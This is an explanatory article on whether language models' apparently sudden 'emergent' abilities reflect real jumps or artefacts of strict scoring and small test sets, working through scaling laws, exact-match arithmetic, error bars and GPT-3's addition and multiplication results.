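# Do larger test sets show smooth improvement where language models seem to gain abilities suddenly?

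## Sudden abilities and the measurement explanation

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Developers train these models at different scales, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, or the number of computing operations (FLOPs). Larger models generally do better, but on some tasks the improvement has looked abrupt. Several models of increasing size do no better than guessing, and then the next one does well. Researchers call such an ability emergent.

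Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The large models may have acquired something that the small ones lacked, or the small models may already have been succeeding occasionally on tests that were too short and too strictly marked to show it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

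### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. A number such as 124 may take more than one token, and one wrong token makes the whole number wrong. With random draws, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

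Training adjusts the parameters so that the model puts more probability on the tokens that actually come next. The loss measures how well the model does this, and lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 for that token, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Even a tiny shift in these probabilities changes the loss.

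Loss falls with scale in a remarkably orderly way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For models with ample data and training time, they fitted the formula

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and it makes no difference whether the doubling starts at one million parameters or at one billion. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar ones for training data and for computing operations, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

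Such laws still work on current designs. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted one to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and used it to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast was within 0.5% throughout the training run, though the model was less than twice the size of the largest one used in the fit. Longer extrapolations deserve more caution. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found published scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and those built from small models unreliable.

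Loss is also an average over every kind of text, so a smooth fall in loss does not guarantee that any particular skill grows smoothly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that as overall loss falls, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on others. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that models learn many separate skills abruptly but at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly.

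Loss can improve smoothly with model size while behaviour changes visibly. In an early experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), researchers asked models from the family of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. But the tiny models gave the right names no significant probability, larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only even larger models got both right.

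### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for marking the answers. Two such rules come up often in this debate.

Exact match gives a score of 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used exact match for its arithmetic tests, with 2,000 random problems of each type. Asked for 48 plus 76, a model scored 1 only if it wrote 124. An answer of 123 scored 0, the same as an answer of 7 or no number at all.

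Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability among those offered, and 0 otherwise. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of this type, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to college mathematics. In one item, the question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and options A to D are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The testers take the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that gives 28% to B, the correct option, and 24% to each of the others scores 1. A model that gives 49% to B and 50% to A scores 0, although it gave the correct option a much higher probability than the first model did.

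The two rules also differ in their chance level, the score a model would get by guessing. It is 25% on four-option questions but usually close to zero on exact match, where there are so many possible wrong answers.

### The 2022 definition

Most of the literature uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Plotted against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

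One of their examples came from MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on it at four sizes, showing each model up to five solved questions before the one it had to answer. The model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 25.9%, the one with 6.7 billion scored 24.9%, and the one with 13 billion scored 26.0%, all about what guessing would give. The model with 175 billion parameters scored 43.9%.

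A small test can't explain the flat part of that curve. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so the random error near chance level is about 0.4 of a percentage point, and a small model that truly answered 30% correctly would have stood out. The steep part is much less certain. No model falls between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so the four scores fit a sudden jump within the gap and a steady climb across it equally well. GPT-3's three-digit addition went from 8% to 80% over the same gap. The other families that Wei and colleagues plotted for MMLU have similar gaps. DeepMind's Gopher goes from 7.1 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, and its successor Chinchilla from 7.1 billion to 70 billion.

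The size threshold for an ability also depends on how a model is trained. UnifiedQA, which has only 11 billion parameters but had extra training on other question-answering data, scored 48.9% on MMLU, beating the largest GPT-3. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that better data or training methods can bring an ability to smaller models. A claim that an ability is "emergent at 175 billion parameters" therefore applies only to one family of models trained in one way.

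They also warned that scoring long answers by exact match can hide small gains that accumulate. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, they found that the loss improved across the small models while the ordinary scores stayed near chance. They did not think this settled the matter. Abrupt rises also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, where a lack of partial credit cannot explain them, and they could not tell from the loss curves at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

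### The 2023 reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turn these doubts into a hypothesis. They suppose that models' per-token error rate falls smoothly and predictably with scale, and they name three factors that could make this improvement look sudden.

According to the measurement explanation, abilities seem to appear suddenly mainly because the score distorts the error rate. Exact match requires every token of the answer to be right, so the per-token probabilities multiply. On a five-token answer, a rise from 50% to 90% accuracy per token raises the score from about 3% to 59%. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only when the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a hidden score that rises steadily with the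 logarithm of scale. If a test records 1 when that score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, even though the hidden score is still rising steadily there. Schaeffer and colleagues report that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade.

They rank a shortage of test items second. A test's resolution, the smallest difference in success rate it can register, is about $1/n$ for one attempt at each of $n$ items. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually get nothing right on a test of 200 items, so it looks wholly unable to do the task. This cause depends on the first one, because the strict score lowers small models' success rates below what a short test can detect.

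The remaining cause is too few large models. If a family has only one or two models in the range where the score climbs, the graph joins distant points with a steep line. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rank this cause against the others, but for MMLU it matters more than the number of questions.

The hypothesis is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. It concerns the same model answers scored in different ways, and it targets a set of published claims. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Some of the disagreement is also about what to measure. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei responded that only the right answer matters for a task like arithmetic, so an abrupt rise in right answers is a real finding whether or not accuracy on individual digits had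 been improving beforehand.

### Four separate claims

"Smooth, continuous, predictable" is how Schaeffer and colleagues describe the improvement that better measurement reveals. That phrase runs together things that can be true or false independently, and people on both sides often argue for one and conclude another. Four claims need separate evidence:

- **Above zero:** small models succeed more often than a model with no ability would. On a multiple-choice test this means above the chance level.
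- **Smooth:** the curve of success rate against scale has no break in it.
- **Gradual:** the curve has no steep rise over a short range of scale.
- **Predictable:** someone who has only the smaller models' scores can forecast the larger models' scores.

One objection in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, rests on the difference between smooth and gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some of their accuracies on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Berti and colleagues reply that going from 10% to 100% is still a large jump in performance, even if the line looks smooth.

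Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

Predictability is also the claim that matters most for anticipating dangerous abilities, because developers want safeguards ready before they are needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, in which the timing of safeguards depends on forecasts of when models will reach a dangerous threshold. Those forecasts fail if smaller models give no usable sign of the dangerous abilities.

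An imagined curve shows how far apart the claims can be. Let $s$ count tenfold steps in scale above the smallest model, and let the true success rate on some exact-match task be

$$p(s) = 0.002 + 0.001\,s + \frac{0.8}{1+e^{-12(s-4)}}.$$

The first two terms produce a slow upward drift, and the last produces an S-shaped rise centred on the model 10,000 times larger than the smallest.

| Scale (smallest model = 1) | True success rate | Straight line through the first four models |
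|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 40.6% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 80.7% | 0.7% |

Every model here has a success rate above zero, and the curve is mathematically smooth. A test of 100 items would probably miss the smallest models' successes, but a test of 100,000 items would find them. A larger test would therefore correct the mistaken belief that small models cannot do the task at all. The improvement would still not be gradual, since most of the S-shaped rise happens while scale grows by a factor of about 2.3. It would not be predictable either. At a scale of 1,000, the S-shaped term adds only 0.0005 of a percentage point to the success rate, and a test would need roughly 200 million items before its random error shrank to that size. Even with excellent data on the first four models, a forecaster would see a steady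 trend and expect 0.6% from the fifth.

Researchers might have predicted the sudden gain from another measurement, such as the success rate on an easier sub-skill that the task depends on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that such measures can make learning predictable, but only if researchers can identify the right one in advance and it faithfully tracks the ability they care about.

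## How a small test set can turn a smooth curve into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues express the measurement explanation as a short formula that derives an exact-match score from a smooth scaling law. Readers can use it to calculate by hand how many correct answers to expect from a small model on a test with a given number of questions.

### From loss to exact match

Take a family of models that share one training recipe and differ only in their number of parameters, $N$. Suppose that their loss per token on the correct answers, $\ell$, falls as a power law:

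$$\ell(N) = (c/N)^{a}.$$

Here $c$ and $a$ are positive constants, and a larger $a$ means a faster fall. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting one token right:

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}.$$

If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the chance of an exact match on an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = p(N)^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

Suppose the answer has five tokens, and four models of increasing size, A to D, have per-token losses of 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss halves from each model to the next, so the underlying improvement is regular.

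| Model | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected correct of 100 | Expected correct of 2,000 | Expected correct of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 9% | 0.0006% | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 6 |
| B | 1.2 | 30% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 5 | 2,479 |
| C | 0.6 | 55% | 5.0% | 5 | 100 | 49,787 |
| D | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 22 | 446 | 223,130 |

On a test of 100 items, the four models would typically get 0, 0, 5 and 22 answers right. Model B gets about one item in 400 right, so the chance that it misses all 100 is $0.9975^{100}$, or 78%. A plot of those scores would seem to show two models with no ability, followed by a sudden jump. With 2,000 items, B would almost certainly get at least one right, but A would still score zero about 99 times in 100. Detecting A's successes takes something like the million-item test, and even there A would get only about six items right.

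The steepness of the rise depends on $a$, not on the length of the answer. Doubling $L$ has the same effect as doubling the loss, so on the usual logarithmic scale of model size it only moves the curve towards larger models. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula as $e^{-Ae^{-\alpha x}}$, where $x$ is the logarithm of model size and $\alpha$ is the $a$ used here. Answer length affects only $A$, which sets where the rise happens.

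A well-known analogy seems to contradict this, but its horizontal axis is not model size. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), $k$ coins must all come up heads. The chance of success rises with one coin's probability of heads, and it rises more sharply when $k$ is larger.

So accuracy can rise abruptly only if the loss on the answers themselves falls fast. For accuracy to climb from 10% to 90%, that loss has to shrink by a factor of about 22. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for average text, and at that rate the climb would require a model more than $10^{17}$ times larger. For the climb to happen within a tenfold increase in size, the exponent $a$ would have to be about 1.3. A smooth fall in average loss therefore can't produce a sudden jump through this formula alone. The loss on the particular task has to fall much faster than the average, and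 the formula doesn't explain why it would.

### What a score of zero shows

A score of zero does rule something out. If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails all of $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx 3/n.$$

If the true success rate were above $3/n$, a test of $n$ questions would produce at least one correct answer more than 95% of the time. After 0 out of 100, the success rate could therefore be anything up to about 3%, which is well above model B's. The bound falls to 0.15% after 0 out of 2,000 and to 0.0003% after 0 out of a million.

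The usual error bars give no hint of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing every benchmark score $\bar{s}$ with its standard error, which for right-or-wrong marking is

$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

A 95% error bar then extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. But when $\bar{s}$ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the score would be reported as "0%, plus or minus 0", which looks like complete certainty.

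Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests for models with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checked how often such 95% error bars contained the true rate. With 100 items, the bars did so 92.5% of the time. This is only slightly below 95%, but it is an average over all success rates, and the argument about emergent abilities concerns the lowest ones. For model B on 100 items, the bar contains the true rate only about 22% of the time, because 78% of tests produce a score of zero and a bar with no width.

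Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, and a Bayesian interval, which starts with every success rate equally likely and updates on the results. Both are easy to compute. For 0 out of 100, their upper limits are 3.7% and 3.6%, respectively, slightly above the $3/n$ bound because they allow for error on both sides. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval also works, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary.

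They accept the usual error bars for tests with thousands of items. That standard is too lenient when accuracy is near zero, because the reliability of the error bars depends on the number of correct answers. Model B would get only five of 2,000 questions right on average, and the usual error bar would miss its true rate about 13% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about $3/p$ items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which is 1,200 items for model B and 490,000 for model A. Measuring the success rate takes more items, because getting the standard error down to a tenth of the rate requires about 100 successes. That means about $100/p$ items, or 40,000 for B and 16 million for A.

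### When guessing earns points

Guessing on a four-option test gets 25% of items right on average, so a single correct answer doesn't show ability, and the tester has to show that the overall score is higher than luck would produce. The score's random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so the number needed to detect a gain of $d$ above chance grows as $1/d^2$.

Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to one model and a fixed chance level of 25%, it becomes

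$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Detecting a gain of five points takes about 590 items, and a gain of one point takes about 14,700. Model B's success rate of 0.25% would show up in 1,200 exact-match items, but detecting a gain of 0.25 points above a 25% chance level takes about 235,000. MMLU, with 14,079 questions, is just about large enough to detect a gain of one point.

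Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescale multiple-choice scores so that their curves can be compared with those for exact match. They subtract the chance level and divide by the most a model could gain above it, so a chance score of 25% becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Rescaling doesn't remove the noise from guessing.

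Even exact match has a chance level. Suppose the five tokens in the worked example are digits. A program that picks digits at random would get all five right an average of ten times in a million tries, and Model A would average six. A big enough test would find Model A's correct answers, but they would be no evidence that it can do arithmetic. When successes are rare, researchers therefore need to calculate the chance level and check that a model scores above it, not just above zero.

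Testing whether improvement is smooth is harder than testing whether models succeed, because it requires telling neighbouring models on the curve apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the detectable difference for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, which cancels out differences in difficulty, lowers this to 8 points. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A curve from a test this size could hide a fairly large jump or show one that isn't there.

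### Linear and logarithmic axes

Adding test items makes a score more precise but doesn't change the model's ability. On a million items, models A to D would score about 0.0006%, 0.25%, 5.0% and 22.3%. On an axis from 0 to 100%, these scores look almost the same as the 0, 0, 5 and 22 from the short test. Model B's score is a quarter of a percentage point higher, and the climb from B to D is as steep as before.

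On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Accuracy increases by a factor of about 400 from A to B, 20 from B to C, and 4.5 from C to D. The curve is therefore steepest between A and B, the two models that looked incapable, and gradually flattens where it previously seemed to take off.

The larger test makes this second picture possible. Jason Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that zero has no logarithm, so a model with no correct answers can't appear on the chart. Changing the other axis doesn't remove the jump either. When Wei replotted one of the 2022 examples with model size on a linear scale, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

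The choice between the two vertical axes depends on the purpose. The linear one suits someone who wants a model to do their sums, because accuracies of 0.25% and 0.0006% are equally useless to them. For forecasting, a third option is to plot $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$, which equals $L\,\ell(N)$ and so falls as a power law. Its values for models A to D are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5. Anyone who had measured A and B accurately would have seen it halve from 12 to 6, and could have halved it again to 3 to forecast C's accuracy of 5%.

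GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition roughly illustrates this with real scores. Berti and colleagues report 1% for the next smaller model. The values of $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ for the three models are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. If the smallest of the three has 6.7 billion parameters, both steps correspond to an exponent of about 0.9, so one smooth curve passes close to all three scores. Fitting that curve to only the two smaller models would have predicted 79% for the largest.

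This calculation was made in hindsight, and some curve will always fit two points. If the true value behind the 1% is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the forecast ranges from about 71% to 87%. Still, the calculation shows that a large jump in accuracy can be compatible with steady progress on another scale. The progress was also unusual, since the loss on addition answers would have fallen by a factor of 11 over the last step, while the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a fall of only 18% in average loss.

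Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found broader evidence for the shape of the curve. They fitted the same formula with $C$ in place of $N$, $-\log(\text{accuracy}) = A/C^{\alpha}$, where $C$ is the number of computing operations in training. It described the S-shaped curves well on twelve benchmarks, using scores from models with up to 17 billion parameters. But when they fitted it for forecasting, they left out the range in dispute, scores less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Several of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, which doesn't require the model to get a string of tokens right, so a good fit there doesn't confirm the explanation based on multiplying token probabilities.

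### How well the assumptions hold

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent. In an appendix to the preprint, they add that the assumption of a constant error rate per token is also empirically false. They defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape.

Errors do not always have to be independent for the formula to hold. The probability that a model writes a particular string is exactly the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given that the first was right, and so on to the end. Researchers normally measure loss this way, giving the model the correct earlier text at each step. If they do so for a single item and then let the model answer by sampling from its own probabilities, the formula is exact for that item, however much errors depend on one another. The formula goes wrong if they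 instead count how often each digit is right in answers that the model wrote by itself, and multiply those rates.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave Llama 2-13B, an open model from Meta, ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers. The model assigned the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it had written the earlier digits of the answer itself, and 0.43 when the researchers supplied those digits correctly. The earlier digits are mathematically irrelevant, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

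The tokens of an answer also differ in difficulty. In the same experiment, the model put an average probability of 0.86 on the correct first digit. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a different pattern in models trained specifically on multiplication, with more than 95% accuracy on the first and last digits and about 10% in the middle. Averaging over digits hides these differences. Suppose a five-digit answer has success rates of 95% on the two outer digits and 10% on the three inner ones. The average is 44%, and $0.44^5$ gives an exact-match score of 1.6%, about 18 times the 0.09% found by multiplying the five individual rates.

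For long answers, counting every token can overstate $L$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. $L$ would then be the number of key tokens, so a 500-token answer with five of them would behave much like model A's five-token sums. The paper also points out that models often correct themselves partway through an answer, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

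Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, the chance of making no errors would fall below one half after 69 turns. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in the test, it fell below one half within 15 turns.

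Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer, and fell further when the conversation contained the model's own mistakes. Only the first effect changes exact-match scores, because a model that has made a mistake has already lost the point. The second effect would lower scores that give partial credit, though models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

Differences in difficulty between items have a bigger effect on the argument about small tests. Schaeffer and colleagues average the logarithm of accuracy and then treat the result as if it were average accuracy, which they acknowledge is a crude approximation. It is exact only if all items are equally hard, and otherwise it understates the accuracy of small models. Suppose model B's average loss is still 1.2 per token, but a tenth of the items are easy for it, with a loss of 0.2, and the others are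 slightly harder than before. Its accuracy is then 3.8% instead of 0.25%, and the chance of scoring zero on 100 items drops from 78% to about 2%. A score of zero is therefore harder to explain by a lack of items when the test has a good mix of easy and hard ones.

The formula also assumes that only one string is correct. That works for the sum of 15 and 23, but most questions have many acceptable answers, and the chance of success is the total probability of all of them. Strict marking can also reject answers for trivial reasons. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that exact match was often too strict because models tended to use slightly different spacing or lacked certain tokens in their vocabulary, so the researchers cleaned up the answers before marking them. If a small model always adds a stray space, it will score zero under exact match however large the test set is,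 so the remedy is better marking.

The score also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Many testers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so that the model always writes its most probable token. The probability of a correct answer to each item then becomes either 0 or 1, and $e^{-L\ell}$ no longer gives the score. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of a correct answer is anywhere between one third and 1. The model averages two thirds when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but scores three quarters at temperature zero. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero merely to reduce noise, because doing so changes what is being measured.

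Every sample-size figure above assumes that the items are unrelated, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or many versions of one problem. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes new school maths problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, ten from each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and error bars that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

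Those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones, according to the standard formula for grouped samples. If a model always solved either every version of a template or none, a score of 0 out of 100 would be equivalent to 0 out of 10, and the upper bound on the success rate would be 26% instead of 3%. Random four-digit additions avoid this problem if the claim is only about four-digit addition.

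## Testing GPT-3 models on more arithmetic problems

A computer can also write random addition problems and mark the answers, and there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers to draw from. Schaeffer and colleagues used such problems to test their claim about short tests directly. They predicted that small models would get some answers right on a larger set of problems, even under exact match.

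Schaeffer and colleagues queried the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers in one task and add two four-digit numbers in the other, with two solved examples in each prompt. On a linear axis, accuracy seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then generated more problems and plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis. Every model scored above chance on both tasks, and they describe the improvement with scale as smooth, continuous and predictable. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as their formula predicts.

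They plot these accuracies on a graph, but neither the main text nor the mathematical appendix gives the number of problems they added. That number determines how precisely they could measure low accuracies. For example, measuring a success rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 100,000 problems.

### How coarse the original test was

OpenAI's original test of GPT-3 had 2,000 problems per task, so each correct answer added 0.05 percentage points to the score. It covered eight model sizes, and the prompts for its best-known results contained 50 solved examples. On four-digit addition, the largest model scored 4% with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with 50, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from prompts with two examples.

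The table converts OpenAI's percentages for the 50-example prompts back into numbers of correct answers. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Parameters | Four-digit additions correct, of 2,000 | Plausible true rate for addition | Two-digit multiplications correct, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0–0.19% | 27 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0.01–0.28% | 58 |
| 760 million | 1 | 0.01–0.28% | 54 |
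| 1.3 billion | 0 | 0–0.19% | 57 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 0.05–0.44% | 85 |
| 6.7 billion | 3 | 0.05–0.44% | 122 |
| 13 billion | 8 | 0.20–0.79% | 141 |
| 175 billion | 510 | 23.6–27.5% | 584 |

For addition, the original test had too few problems to compare the small models. The model with 350 million parameters beat the one with 1.3 billion by a single problem, and the highest plausible value for the smaller model's true success rate is roughly thirty times the lowest. These scores can't show whether accuracy was rising, flat or falling with model size below 2.7 billion parameters.

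Between the 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models at the top of the table, however, accuracy rose about thirtyfold even if the smaller model's true rate was at the top of its range and the larger model's was at the bottom. Extra problems would narrow both ranges without closing that gap. Only testing models of intermediate size could show whether the rise was steady or sudden, and the enlarged test included fewer of them than the original because it left out the 13-billion-parameter model.

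On multiplication, every model in the original test got at least 27 problems right, so the test was already large enough to detect successes. But OpenAI drew the "two-digit" numbers from 0 to 99, so some problems are trivial. About 2% multiply by zero, and about 4% multiply by zero or one. The three models between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.7% to 2.9%. They could have reached that score by solving only some of the trivial problems, which would also explain why their scores barely differ.

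Two-digit multiplication problems also run out quickly, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. Once a tester has used them all, the only way to get more data is to ask for several answers to the same problem.

### What counts as chance

What counts as "above chance" depends on how a program guesses, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not say which chance level they used. Always giving the most common answer works better than writing random digits. For two numbers between 1,000 and 9,999, the most common sum is 10,999, which 9,000 of the 81 million pairs produce, so always answering 10,999 is right about 0.011% of the time.

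The most common products of two numbers from 10 to 99, such as 1,260, each come from 16 of the 8,100 possible pairs, or about 1 in 500. In OpenAI's version, which uses numbers from 0 to 99, always answering 0 would score about 2%, more than the smallest model's 1.35%.

A model that gets the size of the answer about right can beat these fixed guesses without being able to add. Take 3,482 plus 5,167, which is 8,649. A model that only adds the first digits knows that the answer is 8,000 plus something. The rest of the sum comes from two numbers between 0 and 999, whose most common total is 999, so its best guess is 8,999. That guess is wrong here, but the same strategy is right once in 1,000 problems. The odds improve with each further digit that the model takes into account:

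| What the model adds correctly | How often its best guess is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 9,000 |
| The first digits | 1 in 1,000 |
| The first two digits | 1 in 100 |
| The first digits and the last digits | 1 in 100 |
| The first three digits | 1 in 10 |

In OpenAI's test, the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters each got 0.15% of the additions right, or three of 2,000. A fixed guess would do that well only about once in 900 tests, but a model could get about the same score by adding the first digits and guessing the rest. The 13-billion-parameter model got 0.4% right, which is between the expected scores for adding one leading digit and adding two.

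Memorised answers are another possible source of rare successes. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17, or 0.8%. They concluded that memorisation could explain only a trivial fraction of the correct answers. That conclusion is fair for the largest model, which got 80% right, but much weaker for the six smallest, which scored between 0.15% and 0.9% on the same task. Memorising those 17 sums would have been enough to produce most of these scores. Any given four-digit sum should be rarer in the training data, since there are about a hundred times as many possible sums.

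The researchers also found that GPT-3's wrong answers included mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating. The same check would be useful on small models. They are doing some arithmetic if their wrong answers usually have the right last digit or are off by exactly one carry. If the answers are only about the right size, the occasional exact match is probably luck.

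This partial skill still fits the measurement explanation fairly well, since that explanation assumes that parts of the answer improve before the whole answer does. But partial skill doesn't support the stronger reading that small models can already add four-digit numbers, only unreliably.

Test size matters here too. Suppose a model's true success rate is one in 4,500, twice that of the best fixed guess. A tester would need about 90,000 problems for an 80% chance of telling the two apart. On a test of 10,000 problems, the model would get about two right and the fixed guess about one.

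### How far the enlarged test supports a smooth curve

Testing four models is enough to show that the small ones sometimes succeed, but it reveals little about how accuracy changes with model size. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, a gap that could hide a sudden rise, as in the MMLU results.

The prediction that accuracy falls as answers get longer is more specific, and the evidence for it is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues compare target lengths from one to five, although the sum of two four-digit numbers always has four or five digits. They do not explain in the main text what the shorter lengths refer to. GPT-3's tokens can also contain several digits, so the number of digits in an answer only approximates the number of tokens in the formula.

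OpenAI's results offer a loose comparison. Given 50 examples, the largest model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit, 25.5% on four-digit and 9.3% on five-digit. Each extra digit multiplied accuracy by a different factor (0.80, then 0.32, then 0.36). But the numbers being added get longer along with the answer, which may make each digit harder to work out.

Showing that improvement is predictable requires a forecast, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not make one for the largest model. They report that the measured curves qualitatively match their mathematical model. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law with model size, extrapolating from OpenAI's scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters gives about 5% on four-digit addition for the 175-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 25.5%.

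That forecast hardly counts as a failure, because it was based on only three and eight correct answers from the two smaller models. Sampling error alone would allow predictions from less than 0.1% to about 30%. If those models had scored the same percentages on 100,000 problems, the range would have been about 4% to 8%, and the formula would clearly have failed for this task. A larger test can therefore provide evidence against the measurement explanation as well as for it.

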